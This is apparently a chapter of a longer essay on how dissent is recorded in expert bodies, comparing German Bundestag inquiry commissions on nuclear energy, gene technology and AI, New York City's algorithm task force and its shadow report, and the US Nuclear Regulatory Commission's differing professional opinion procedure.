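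The parties' parliamentary groups fill the seats with MPs and experts. They try to agree on a common list of experts and, if they fail, divide the expert seats in proportion to their strength. In the gene technology commission of 1984, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) had four MPs, the Social Democrats (SPD) three, and the liberal FDP and the Greens one each. The Greens, who had only just entered parliament, accepted a common list of experts on which, by Gill's account, they were underrepresented. In more recent commissions, the records list each expert beside the party that nominated them. This shows readers whose side an expert is on, but also makes it easy for MPs to dismiss an expert's objection as party politics.

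Small groups of members draft a commission's report, and the whole commission votes on it. Members who lose the vote can add a signed minority report to the official paper, and the majority cannot exclude it just because they dislike it. In 1986 the gene technology commission published the Greens' minority report although most members were furious about it.

| Commission | Voting members | Meetings, including working groups | Signed disagreement in the report |
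|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, 1979–1980 | 7 MPs, 8 experts | 46 | Minority votes on disputed sections; eleven assessments of four energy paths |
| Gene technology, 1984–1987 | 9 MPs, 8 experts | 101 | A minority report by the Greens |
| AI, 2018–2020 | 19 MPs, 19 experts | 94 | 71 minority reports and 6 replies |

### Four energy paths

In December 1978 the Bundestag agreed that work should continue on the SNR 300 at Kalkar, a prototype fast breeder (a reactor that can produce more fissile material than it uses). MPs wanted to vote again before the reactor started up. In March 1979 they unanimously appointed a commission to prepare for that vote and to examine, among other things, what would follow if Germany gave up nuclear power. Construction continued during the inquiry.

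The parties nominated experts with opposed views, including one from an institute of applied ecology in Freiburg and one from an electricity company in Dortmund. *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1980) reprints the opening speech, in which the chairman, Reinhard Ueberhorst of the SPD, asked supporters of nuclear power to help design an energy supply that could do without it, and opponents to name criteria that would make it acceptable to them if engineers could meet them. This comes close to adversarial collaboration, because each side had to work out what would need to be true for the other to be right. The commission also paid for a study by a scientist who had coordinated a critical review of the planned nuclear waste centre at Gorleben, and put the same three questions to him and to the industry.

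The members jointly described four energy "paths" for the next fifty years before judging any of them. All four used the same assumptions about population and household comfort but differed in energy savings, economic change and technology. Path 1 combined the fastest economic growth with the most nuclear power, and Path 2 had less of both. Paths 3 and 4 used no nuclear power and relied on "very strong" and "extreme" energy saving, respectively.

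All fifteen members then signed assessments of these paths. The eleven assessments ran to about fifty pages in total. The three CDU/CSU members wrote one together, while the three SPD members each wrote their own, so a reader could compare views within a party as well as between parties. The members had agreed on four criteria for judging an energy system: its economics and its international, environmental and social compatibility. They said that weighing these against one another was a political judgement and could not be done with a quantitative model. Readers could therefore see why two members might accept the same calculations but prefer different paths.

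Describing the options side by side raised the problem of false balance again. In a Bundestag parliamentary question, MPs asked whether the government really thought all four paths were equally practicable. They suspected that nobody had properly examined how the different energy costs and investments would affect the economy, especially on the two paths that saved the most energy. But publishing the assumptions also let the sceptics check specific points, and they argued that one variant of the critics' own proposals, designed to minimise oil use, needed a steady expansion of nuclear power.

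The commission reached full agreement only on the criteria and the description of the paths. It adopted the other sections, on policy for the 1980s, energy saving, reactor safety, nuclear waste and the breeder reactor, by broad majorities.

Members also disagreed about whether the commission should continue. The majority called their report an interim one and asked the next Bundestag to let the commission finish its work. The three CDU/CSU MPs dissented in a minority vote of about a page, which directly follows the passage it disputes and cites paragraphs by number. They expected no significantly different findings from further work on questions where the commission had already made recommendations. They also argued that recent events had confirmed the need for quick action to secure the energy supply, so ordinary parliamentary committees should deal with the remaining work.

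The two texts also differ, less obviously, in the studies they propose. Both sides wanted a review of the literature on severe accidents in the breeder's core. The majority wanted a second study to compare the breeder's risks with those of a modern conventional reactor, but the minority wanted a study of the breeder alone. The minority replaced the majority's third study, on the right size for a plant to reprocess spent fuel, with one on the long-term prospects of renewable energy. It also dropped an assessment of how different energy systems would affect society, including in war, terrorism and sabotage.

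A reader can find each of these differences in a few minutes, which is far more than the disclaimers of the two AI panels allow. The main weakness is that the three MPs did not explain why they had removed the comparison with a conventional reactor, which might have been the most useful evidence for the later vote. The minority wanted faster decisions, so the episode also shows that dissent is not only for people who want to slow a technology down.

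### The Greens against the gene technology report

In 1984 both the Greens and the SPD proposed an inquiry into gene technology. The Greens wanted it to draw up measures to stop genetic engineering experiments, with a list of revocable exceptions. The SPD wanted it to examine the technology's opportunities and risks. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can compel it to appoint a commission, and Gill argues that an opposition party's best chance of prevailing over the majority is to use this right and write the terms of reference itself. The SPD instead agreed the terms with the governing CDU/CSU. The commission was to examine foreseeable applications in fields such as health, food and the environment, and to suggest how the state could promote research for sensible uses.

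The commission met in private, over the objections of the Greens' MP, Hickel. Its scientific staff could attend but could speak only when a member asked them a question. Gill thinks this explains why some of the report's recommendations contradict its own factual chapters. The livestock chapter, for instance, warned that large gains in one trait harm an animal's overall health, yet the commission recommended gene technology in animal breeding without reservation. The recommendations were at the front of the report, followed by some 400 pages of small print that included the warnings.

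At the second-to-last meeting, the Greens presented a minority report that contradicted the majority's on every essential point. Dann, who had taken over Hickel's seat when the Greens rotated their MPs, introduced it. Most other members were outraged. They had made concessions to the Greens during drafting and felt cheated when the party rejected the result anyway.

Their complaint has some force. If members can bargain over the majority's text and then disown it, the others may be less willing to bargain next time. But concessions can improve a text regardless of who signs it, and members who had to give up the right to dissent in order to influence the text would face the same pressure as under a consensus rule. Requiring members to circulate a draft of their minority report a month or two before the commission ended would probably have been a better remedy, because the majority would have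 had time to answer it or change its own text.

Another member, the philosopher of science Wolfgang van den Daele, defended the search for agreement. According to Gill, he argued that the commission had avoided deeper analysis that would have endangered its minimal consensus, because proposals with joint support had the best chance of becoming law. Van den Daele accepted that this made the report less likely to mobilise the public. Gill doubts that the strategy worked. He says the commission's 150 recommendations were too fragmented for parliament to handle quickly, and that MPs debated them late at night with ten minutes for each party, although the Bundestag did refer them to thirteen committees.

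The commission nevertheless made one recommendation that clearly came from internal disagreement. Its members could not agree on who should write a study of gene technology and evolution, so they sent written questions to ten scientists. Nearly all the ecologists among them advised caution about releasing modified organisms. Some supporters of the technology then gave up part of their position, and the commission recommended a five-year moratorium on releasing genetically modified microorganisms. This happened during drafting, before the Greens presented their minority report. Hickel had pressed for broader questions from the start, in a loose alliance with a Catholic theologian on the commission. A dissenting member can therefore influence a commission's work even when her party's minority report has no effect.

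Germany's Genetic Engineering Act followed in 1990. It made laboratory work and releases subject to registration or permits, and so allowed releases case by case. The Greens had wanted a general ban with exceptions, and on that central point the law went against them. (The European Union has since taken over much of the decision about modified crops.)

While the commission was still sitting, the research minister was preparing to relax the safety guidelines for genetic laboratories. According to Gill, he refused to postpone the change or give the commission a say in it.

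### Seventy-one minority reports on AI

The Bundestag's AI commission worked through six project groups, on subjects such as health, work and the media. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two of its members, report that its final document of 28 October 2020 had about 800 pages and included 71 minority reports and 6 replies to them. If no reply addressed more than one minority report, at least 65 of the 71 received no printed answer.

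In an earlier summary by the project group on AI and the economy, which the Deutscher Bundestag published in December 2019, the majority wanted the state to spend more on AI and to direct the money to start-ups, applied research, and small and medium-sized firms. A minority objected in a footnote that AI as such does not deserve public money, and that the state should fund only AI that serves the common good.

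The group also disagreed about whether AI systems are value-neutral, an "empty shell" that users fill. The two disputes are probably connected. If AI is an empty shell, the state can support it broadly and regulate harmful uses later, but if developers build values into a system, the choice of what to fund already matters. This argument would make the minority's position more useful to a minister, but the footnote omits it. The footnote also does not identify the members who held the view or give their number.

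The majority considered obstacles to collecting and processing personal data a problem for AI in Europe. According to a second footnote, the SPD and the Greens did not regard data protection as a hindrance. Since the SPD was then governing with the CDU/CSU, the government could see from the footnote that its own coalition was divided.

The group handled factual disagreements better. Some members expected AI to raise productivity and improve lives, while others feared that it would worsen existing problems of social justice and employment. Both sides could cite studies, but the group found no generally accepted data with reliable forecasts. It therefore recommended that Germany collect data on AI's economic effects, which might bring the two sides closer.

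According to the same summary, members would submit their minority reports only with the final report, so for ten months readers had the majority's recommendations and a few footnotes. Ministers could act on those recommendations without waiting for the minority reports. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* is the government's answer to the Greens, who asked before the final report appeared how far the government had carried out the recommendations from the first half of the inquiry. A minority report has less chance of changing ministers' minds if it arrives after they have started to act.

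Every party approved the final report except the Left, which abstained (Hoffmann 2020, *Nicht besonders clever*). Petra Sitte, a Left MP on the commission, explained that the report defined Germany's development only in competition with the United States and China and lacked proposals for a different European approach. The report contained 71 dissents, and the right to object to one passage probably made it easier to accept the rest.

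### Whether anyone reads them

There are no figures on how many people read the minority reports, but commission members Schröder and Röspel called the whole document almost impossible to get an overview of. They produced a shorter edition for trade unionists. Schröder, a union official whom the SPD had nominated as an expert, added a chart comparing 21 union demands with the commission's positions. He judged that the commission fully agreed with 15, partly agreed with four and did not agree with two, one on state-supported part-time training and one on protecting whistleblowers.

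This is a sensible way to make a long report usable, but it worked for one audience that had the staff and the motive to produce it. The editors openly listed Schröder's personal preferences among their reasons for choosing passages. A minister's office would need a different selection, preferably made by someone with less of a stake in the result.

Publicity at the time did little to direct readers to the dissents. In Röspel (2020), *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, a press release from the day of publication, the SPD's spokesman said that the members had "sometimes argued" and listed recommendations his party had secured, but did not mention the minority reports. Hoffmann's article covered the Left's abstention and the members' failure to agree on an "algorithm TÜV", an inspection body modelled on Germany's vehicle testing organisations, but not the minority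 reports either. Two short texts prove little about readership, but they suggest that a single vote on the report can easily overshadow 71 separate objections.

Rival positions were easier to find in the nuclear report, partly because it was about a quarter as long as the AI report. Its table of contents names who wrote each assessment of the energy paths. A two-page index could have served the same purpose in the AI report by listing each disputed recommendation, who opposed it, the main reason and the page of any reply.

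Another Enquete commission, on the internet and digital society, tried to make disagreement visible as it happened. It broadcast all 20 of its full sessions online, although some people had feared that members would stage fights for the cameras and do the real bargaining elsewhere. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2013) found that members still worked with concentration in public, though some felt that the closed project groups were more constructive. Fewer people than expected used the blogs and forums. The nuclear commission had chosen to work in private for a related reason, to help its members understand one another and move closer together. Private drafting with signed dissent at the end seems a reasonable compromise if readers can find the dissent.

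### A position outside the inquiry

Even a perfect index would not help with views that a commission never examines. In a passage that Schröder and Röspel reproduce, the AI commission stated that no existing system came close to human abilities. It acknowledged that scientists disputed how close AI could get, but described such a development as very unlikely in the short or medium term. It confined its work to "weak" AI, meaning systems already in use or realistic within the next few years.

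The commission thus used a forecast to limit the scope of its work. The sentence leaves out who thought human-level AI very unlikely and how many years the medium term covers. A member who disagreed could perhaps have written a minority report about that page, but would have had to start from almost nothing, whereas a minority report on bias or data protection could draw on months of hearings and drafts.

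The commission had good reasons for the limit. It had two years, and German legislators already faced decisions about discrimination and liability. The forecast was also common in 2020. Its weakness was that the commission did not name developments that would make the question worth reopening. If it had, the Bundestag could have watched for them. By 2026, both international panels were discussing loss of control.

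The joint text also favoured one of the disputed positions. In his press release, Röspel quoted the report's description of AI as "the next stage of digitalisation" and presented it as a more factual way to discuss a subject that frightens many people. This description is close to the position that Narayanan and Kapoor later called "AI as normal technology". They may be right, but a commission cannot test their position by studying only existing and near-term systems.

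The gene technology commission had excluded a position in a similar way. The Greens asked it to compare industrial farming with organic farming as an alternative to genetic engineering. Voigt, a CDU member, would consider alternatives only where gene technology showed high risks. The majority saw no such risks, so it postponed the question and then passed it to the government as the last of its recommendations on the subject. The Greens had to prove the danger before the commission would look at the alternative, even if it might have been better for other reasons.

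Van den Daele's objection to them was fair. A commission can compare nuclear power stations with other ways of supplying energy because they have one main purpose, to produce electricity. Gene technology has many purposes, and he thought a commission could compare alternatives only for selected examples. The same is true of AI. Still, a few examples would have been better than none, and organic farming was an obvious one.

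The nuclear commission had the advantage of written instructions to study a future without nuclear power. It also treated unlikely events differently, because its agreed criteria required energy systems to be politically acceptable both in their risk, calculated as probability times damage, and in the greatest damage they could cause. The commission therefore couldn't dismiss a possible disaster just because it was unlikely. The comparison with AI isn't exact, because engineers were already building the breeder and nobody had built human-level AI. But under a similar rule, the AI commission would have had to ask how bad the consequences of human-level AI could be before setting the subject aside.

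### The search for influence on policy

None of the three commissions provides a clear case of a minority report that changed policy. The CDU/CSU members lost their argument against continuing the nuclear inquiry. On 26 May 1981 the Bundestag voted by majority to appoint a second commission, at the request of the SPD and FDP, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung und Technologie* (1985). The Greens did not get their ban on genetic engineering. In the AI commission, the successes the SPD announced were all recommendations of the commission as a whole.

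Researchers continued to use the commission's four energy paths after its votes. In *Sozialverträglichkeit unterschiedlicher Energiesysteme*, Renn, Albrecht-Lohmar and colleagues tested all four for social acceptability. They asked interest groups how they would judge an energy system, turned the answers into indicators, and had experts and randomly chosen people apply them to the paths. They could do this because the commission had worked out the paths without nuclear power as carefully as the others. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, as Paths 3 and 4 had envisaged in principle. The commission deserves little of the credit, since the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima and decades of protest came in between, but it helped to keep a rejected option available for study.

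Minority reports might have had effects that nobody recorded, for example if an official read one and changed a draft law without mentioning it. In July 1980 the CDU/CSU suggested a way to make such effects easier to trace. A motion signed by Helmut Kohl, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entschließungsantrag der Fraktion der CDU/CSU* (1980), called on the government to respond by 15 September to the recommendations of both the majority and the minority.

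Ten days before that date, Lenzer, Pfeifer and colleagues (1980) complained in *Stellungnahme der Bundesregierung zum Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergiepolitik“* that the government had still taken no position on the report. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beratung des Berichts der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergiepolitik“* (1981) shows that the government answered further CDU/CSU questions about the report the following May. The Bundestag's research committee reported on it only in December 1981, more than seventeen months after publication. A standing duty to answer both sides by a fixed date would have required ministers to write only a few pages, and would have shown which of the minority's arguments they accepted and why they rejected the rest.

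## New York City's algorithm task force and the report written outside it

A New York City task force studied the city's algorithms in 2018 and 2019. Unlike outvoted members of a German commission, its members had no right to print their objections in its report. Dissatisfied members testified to the City Council or talked to reporters, and advocacy groups published their own report.

The task force studied automated decision systems, or software that makes decisions or helps officials make them. New York's agencies use such systems in child protection, school admissions and policing, so the task force was concerned with present harms, mainly bias and secrecy. Its members still disagreed about how much the city should disclose and who should be able to enforce the rules.

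### A law without a right to information

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the council's technology committee, introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), the report written outside the task force, traces how the bill was narrowed. Officials said publication would create security risks and help people game the systems. A later draft instead required the mayor to publish a list of all the systems. The council dropped that requirement too, leaving only a task force, and passed the bill in December by 47 votes to 0. It became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

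The law let de Blasio appoint every member and the chair. It gave the task force 18 months to recommend, among other things, how people could obtain an explanation of an automated decision and how the city could tell whether a system disproportionately affected a protected group, such as people of one race or religion. It did not specify how many members had to support a recommendation or what dissenting members could do, and it gave members no right to see any of the systems.

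The final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) lists 20 people. Nine of them, including all three chairs, worked for the city government whose systems they were studying. The six who were not chairs came from agencies, including the police department. The other 11 members were academics, lawyers, civil rights advocates and a representative of the technology industry. Advocates had recommended several of them, so de Blasio had not picked only his allies.

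### The dispute over access

On 4 April 2019, nearly 11 months after the mayor had announced the task force, two of its members criticised it before the council's technology committee. *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019) reported that the city had not identified "even a single system" to them, despite numerous requests. The day before the hearing, the city had suggested for the first time that it might provide two examples, but it gave no date.

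Both are academics who study fairness in algorithms. They accepted that privacy and security could justify some secrecy, but argued that members could not weigh those concerns without basic details of actual systems. The task force had begun developing "ADS Cards", forms on which an agency would describe a system, but the city had made it abandon them for reasons the two members did not know. They asked the council to press the city for information and, if that failed, to give members a legal right to request it. They also wanted more time if necessary and closer council oversight.

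At the same hearing, the task force's chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, revealed that the city did not plan to list its systems, even for task force members. According to Richardson, the chairs admitted that the task force had not yet agreed on what an automated decision system was.

Albert Fox Cahn also testified. He was a lawyer who had attended meetings in place of his employer, a member of the task force. In Cahn and O'Sullivan (2019), *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, he complained that officials set the agendas and that an outside foundation had been writing a first draft of the report until members objected. He asked for a final report that preserved "members' competing positions" rather than one with "artificial consensus". The chairs had more than seven months to arrange this and would not have needed secret information to do so.

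The public criticism may have helped the task force get access to the city's systems. The task force had seen none by April, but by November it had reviewed four, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. The city had apparently started to consider examples just before the hearing, perhaps because the hearing was approaching, so the testimony was probably not the only cause. PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) points out that the final report does not identify the four systems or describe what members learned from them.

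### Disagreement without names

The report came out on 19 November 2019. In their opening letter, the chairs described its recommendations as "consensus-based". A chapter called "Challenges" then acknowledges four main disagreements:

- Some members wanted a broad definition of an automated decision system, so that the city would not overlook harmful tools. Others feared that it would cover ordinary spreadsheets and make the recommendations unworkable.
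- Some wanted more specific recommendations, including detailed reporting on each system. Others thought this would suggest more certainty than the task force had.
- Some wanted the city's proposed central office for algorithms to have powers of enforcement, and others did not.
- Some thought they needed to examine systems already in use. Others doubted that they could identify suitable examples or that the city could lawfully share them.

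This is more than the UN panel's disclaimer offers, and on most points a reader can follow the reasoning of both sides. But the report attributes every view to "some members" or "other members", so a reader can't tell whether the nine officials opposed the 11 outsiders on enforcement or the outsiders were divided among themselves. The difference matters because the officials had an obvious interest in keeping their agencies free of enforcement.

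Meredith Whittaker, a task force member and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, said that she and other non-governmental members had repeatedly argued for the broad definition, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*. Officials could then have explained publicly why they wanted a narrower one, but nothing required them to.

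The task force also admitted that it had sometimes chosen a more general recommendation over a more specific one to reach consensus. Members disagreed about enforcement, for example, so the report gave the central office only the functions they could agree on and made no recommendation on enforcement powers. A vote with signed dissents would have given the council a recommendation and the best arguments against it.

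It is also unclear what the task force meant by consensus. The mayor's office told PoliticsNY that 19 of the 20 members and chairs had reached consensus on the recommendations. One objector therefore could not block the text, though several might have. The office did not name the twentieth member, and the report does not mention that anyone withheld agreement. The council had to learn from a press statement that one member had not agreed, and it still would not have known why.

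### The report from outside

*Confronting Black Boxes* is the work of an outside coalition rather than the task force's minority. The AI Now Institute published it on 4 December, 15 days after the official report. Rashida Richardson, the institute's director of policy research, edited it, and another 26 contributors came mostly from AI Now and from civil rights and legal groups such as the New York Civil Liberties Union. None of them was among the 20 people listed in the official report, although Cahn had attended early meetings. Whittaker, whose institute published it, is the only listed member among its endorsers.

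The other outsiders on the task force did not necessarily agree with the report written outside it. Stoyanovich, who had sharply criticised the process in April, told PoliticsNY in December that the city should have given members more access from the start, but that the official report was "significant progress". She particularly valued its recommendations on public education, and said the aim had been to advise the city, not to change policy immediately. Whittaker told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force To Study How It Uses Algorithms* (2019) that the report could have been written without a task force. Two separate dissents, or one dissent and one supporting statement, would have shown the council this difference.

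The outside report covers all six subjects that the law gave the task force, so the two sets of recommendations are easy to compare.

| Subject | Official report | Shadow report |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Publish agencies' reports on their systems where the law allows, after legal and security review, starting with the highest-priority systems | Publish a list of systems online and in public libraries, with no exceptions to the list itself |
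| Enforcement | Create a central office to guide agencies and recommend how to resolve problems | Create a permanent independent body that can enforce the rules against agencies |
| Disproportionate harm | Develop a way to assess systems, and bring officials together to plan a response | Stop using the system at once if a comparable procedure without automation exists; if stopping would do more harm, redesign the system with people from the affected groups |

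The coalition could be more specific because it did not need the agencies' agreement. For instance, it told the fire department to decide where to place crews using data on actual damage instead of modelled response times. The task force had chosen not to single out any type of system. But the coalition had no access to the city's confidential records either, and relied on public sources, including a list of known systems that AI Now had compiled in April.

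The shadow report also needed critical review, because it probably misworded a test for discrimination. It suggests, as an example, a presumption against any system that affects a protected group at a rate that "varies by four-fifths or more". The coalition probably meant the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the best-treated group's rate as a warning sign. Suppose a system approves 50 per cent of one group's applications and 35 per cent of another's. The second rate is 70 per cent of the first, so the employment rule would flag the system. Taken literally, the shadow report's wording would flag it only if the second rate fell to 10 per cent, which is four-fifths lower than 50 per cent. An official reply might well have caught this, and the coalition could then have corrected it.

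The coalition did not respond to the official report in detail either, because, as Richardson explains, its contributors wrote "in anticipation of" that report and did not formally review it. They therefore could not address the task force's argument that too much detail would suggest false certainty, and readers have two sets of proposals with little direct argument between them.

### What the city answered

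PoliticsNY's *"Shadow Report" Clashes With City Algorithms Report* reports that the mayor's office, when asked about the coalition's claims, stood by the official report and cited the support of 19 members. Laura Feyer, a spokeswoman, also said every public comment was included in the material the task force used in its deliberations. She told MuckRock and WNYC that there was an "overwhelming consensus" on the main recommendations, although not everyone agreed on every issue.

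This reasonably answers anyone who thought most members had rejected the report, but it does not address the complaint that members had to make recommendations about systems the city would not show them. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* reports that a city spokesman did not reply when asked why the task force had not provided a catalogue of systems.

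The city answered Cahn mostly by questioning how much he knew. In his Fast Company article *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*, he claimed that the city already had documents describing the performance and intended use of dozens of systems, and had kept them from the task force. The spokesman told Nextgov that Cahn had attended only three of several dozen meetings and events and had "completely misrepresented the facts of the process". Cahn's attendance is relevant to his account of the meetings but not to whether the documents existed, which the city could have settled by saying whether it had them.

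The day the official report came out, de Blasio acted on one of its recommendations by creating an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer through an executive order. The officer was to serve as a central resource for agencies and the public, and sat in the Mayor's Office of Operations, which was run by the task force's chair, Thamkittikasem. *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019), from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which Cahn founded, notes that the officer's first report was due in December 2020 and that the position's resources and power were unclear. The position was much closer to the official proposal than to the independent enforcement body that the coalition wanted.

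The coalition had more reason to welcome a bill that Peter Koo, Vacca's successor as chair of the council's technology committee, proposed on 26 November. Under the bill, agencies would report every year on the systems they use, a requirement similar to the list that the council had removed from Vacca's bill two years earlier. The shadow report came out eight days after Koo's bill, so it cannot have prompted it. The coalition's long campaign might have, or the testimony in April, or Koo's own frustration, since he had questioned the chairs in writing after the hearing.

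### Speaking out, staying and resigning

Public criticism gave the dissenters in New York advantages that a minority report might not have. Stoyanovich and Barocas could speak seven months before the official report, while the city could still change course, whereas the German AI commission's minority reports arrived with its final report. The coalition could also choose its own subjects and length, and reporters covered its work. But people who read that coverage depended on reporters to describe the work accurately. PoliticsNY wrote that the coalition wanted agencies to publish all their source code, when the shadow report had only listed source code among the technical details that a system's public entry might contain.

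Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, served on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission on ethics guidelines. In 2019 he also objected publicly, saying the group had softened its proposed "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. The New York task force similarly admitted that consensus had made its recommendations more general. As a member, Metzinger could describe a change that outsiders might not have noticed. However, not everyone who reads the guidelines will see his objection, and colleagues who preferred the softer wording have no duty to explain their choice.

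Resignation is a stronger form of public dissent, but it has a cost that is easy to overlook. Nobody is known to have resigned from the New York task force in protest. Cahn stopped attending in January 2019 because he changed jobs, and afterwards he could campaign freely, but the city used his short attendance against him. It could not dismiss Whittaker in that way, because she had stayed to the end. Resigning also removes the dissenter from the count. If the one member who withheld agreement had left early, the mayor's office could have claimed that all 19 remaining members agreed. For someone who still has access to the discussions, it will often be better to stay and object in public, unless staying would lend their name to a report they think harmful. (City employees on such a body run greater risks, and the protection of staff who report danger is a separate matter.)

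Under Local Law 49, the task force was to dissolve 60 days after submitting its report, so it had more than a month left when the shadow report appeared. In that time, the chairs could have invited each member to add a signed statement of a page or two and published a reply to the coalition's main recommendations. The coalition could still have written what it liked, and the council would have had the city's reasons for rejecting an independent enforcement body. A future law could require both the invitation to members and the reply.

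## Dissent inside a regulator

The nine city officials on New York's task force could not object in public without criticising their own employer. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors, can object in writing if they think the agency has got a technical question wrong. A senior manager has to reply with reasons, whereas Donelan was able to pass over the Lords committee's call for red teaming. Staff who object have no vote and must still help carry out the decision.

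### From a conversation to a formal opinion

The NRC's directive on differing professional opinions (2023) recommends that staff first discuss a disagreement informally with a supervisor or with the managers responsible for the disputed position. The NRC expects these discussions to resolve most issues and sets no time limit for them. Nobody has to keep a record, so nobody can count how many disputes end at this stage. The NRC's *Open Door Policy* (2015) also allows employees to take a concern to managers above their own supervisor.

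If the disputed document is still a draft, an employee assigned to review it can refuse to concur. *Fission Stories #194*, a 2015 post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, describes an inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina. Ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed the draft, and any of them could have filed a non-concurrence. Managers can still issue the document after considering an objection.

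A recent objection reached the agency's politically appointed commissioners. NRC staff had proposed cutting back routine reactor inspections and changing the test for whether an inspector's finding is "more than minor". At least one employee disagreed with the new test, and the staff wrote in their paper to the commissioners that they had considered "an alternative view expressed through a non-concurrence". The commissioners knew of the objection when they approved the changes, including the new test, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum of 25 March.

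An employee who still disagrees after the NRC has adopted a position can file a differing professional opinion. Contractors can file one too. The 2023 directive sets a goal for each step, in business days:

1. The employee fills in a form describing the agency's position, the objection, its importance for safety, what may happen if the agency does not change its mind, and the alternatives. The employee can also suggest colleagues for a review panel.
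2. The programme's manager checks within 10 days whether the case qualifies, and may spend another 10 trying to settle it informally.
3. A panel forms within 10 days. It normally has three members, including one from the employee's list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and nobody on the panel should have authority over the employee.
4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and reports within 75 days.
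5. The head of the office that produced the disputed document decides within 30 days. The panel's conclusions are not binding, but the decision must include reasons that an independent reader can understand.

These goals total 135 business days, or a little over six months. The disputed position normally stays in force during that time, although senior managers can act at once if the opinion concerns an immediate danger to the public.

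The directive requires both sides to give reasons, while the rules for the International AI Safety Report don't require reasons from either side. Under the directive, panels must also disregard the employee's qualifications and possible motives. New York's spokesman, by contrast, responded to Cahn partly by citing the number of meetings Cahn had attended.

In the last step, the head of an office rules on a complaint about that office's own work, which is an obvious weakness. The 2023 directive therefore gives employees, but not contractors, 15 business days to appeal. Most appeals go to the executive director for operations, who runs the NRC's staff. The commissioners hear appeals from offices that report directly to them. The NRC aims to decide an appeal within 77 business days, and the decision is final.

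While a case is open, only people who need the documents may see them, although staff can discuss the case at public meetings of the NRC's advisory committees if they coordinate with their managers. When the case closes, the employee says whether the file should become public, but management decides. If the file is public and the disputed document has gone out for public comment, the official notice of that document must refer to the file.

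Staff must also attach the case file when they send a related document to the commissioners. But the manager who signs the document may choose not to mention the dissent in the text, and a busy commissioner could easily miss an attachment.

### Michael Peck and the faults near Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon is a two-reactor nuclear plant on the California coast, owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). The discovery of the nearby Shoreline fault in 2008 led to new studies of the earthquake risk. Michael Peck was then the NRC's senior resident inspector at the plant.

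Peck's *Differing Professional Opinion* relied on a report that PG&E had sent to the NRC in 2011, which said that three local faults could produce much stronger shaking than the "safe shutdown earthquake", the basis for the plant's design. Peck argued that the NRC's response was inconsistent with its own regulations and with the plant's licence. He wanted PG&E to apply for a licence amendment, and New Times, a local newspaper, reports that he thought the plant should close while the NRC considered the application.

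He was concerned that running a plant outside its design basis wears away the safety margins that regulation is meant to preserve. The summary in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains* states that he noted no immediate or significant safety issue. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* reports that he found PG&E had not fully evaluated whether the Shoreline fault could damage vital components, and that its related evaluations had used methods the NRC did not accept.

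The NRC's staff relied on a 1970s analysis of whether the plant could withstand a large earthquake on the offshore Hosgri fault. They treated the Shoreline fault as a lesser case of the same hazard, so they reasoned that a plant able to withstand a Hosgri earthquake could withstand this one too. Peck answered that the Hosgri analysis did not replace the design earthquake in the licence. The two sides were partly answering different questions. The staff could have been right that the reactors would survive even if Peck was also right that PG&E had not shown it in the way its licence required.

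Peck refused to concur with an NRC document in 2012, then filed his differing opinion on 19 July 2013, according to New Times. (One Friends of the Earth release dates the filing to June.) The panel sided with the staff. He appealed, arguing again that the plant was operating outside its licence, and lost. The NRC published its answer to the appeal on 10 September 2014, almost 14 months after he filed his differing opinion. According to New Times' *Solid Ground*, a second report, which called the plant safe, came out within an hour of that answer.

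The reactors kept running throughout. The environmental group Friends of the Earth (2014) described Peck's opinion as a dissent from the decision to let them run. Peck wanted PG&E to do the missing analysis before running the reactors any further. The procedure gave him a panel and two decisions, but it did not make PG&E do that.

The public learned about the dispute while the case was still open. Peck had asked the NRC to publish his opinion, but the agency had not done so when the Associated Press reported on it and Friends of the Earth posted a copy online. In *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014), the group accused the NRC of suppressing the opinion for more than a year. On the day of the appeal decision, NRC staff urgently emailed one another about getting the file online because they expected a lot of public interest.

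The NRC has a good reason for keeping an open case private, because it does not want either side to use the documents to pressure the panel. But people living near the plant also had an interest in the argument, and 14 months is a long time to wait. The 2023 directive already requires each panel to write a summary of the issues and agree it with the employee. If the NRC published that summary straight away, with security details removed, outsiders would know what the dispute was about without seeing the panel's discussions.

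Critics outside the agency did not accept the outcome. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had obtained internal NRC emails and memos, thought there was little doubt that Peck's findings were correct. Peck's own *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* (2014) was more generous, saying that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations. He lost but still regarded the process as serious, which is roughly what Beatty and Moore hope for from deliberative acceptance.

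### How often staff object, and what they fear

In a 2025 report to the US Congress, the NRC counted 63 differing professional opinions since 2008, fewer than four a year. Employees appealed 25 of the decisions, and only one appeal changed the outcome. These figures do not include how many employees persuaded the first decision-maker, so the procedure as a whole may succeed much more often than the appeals did.

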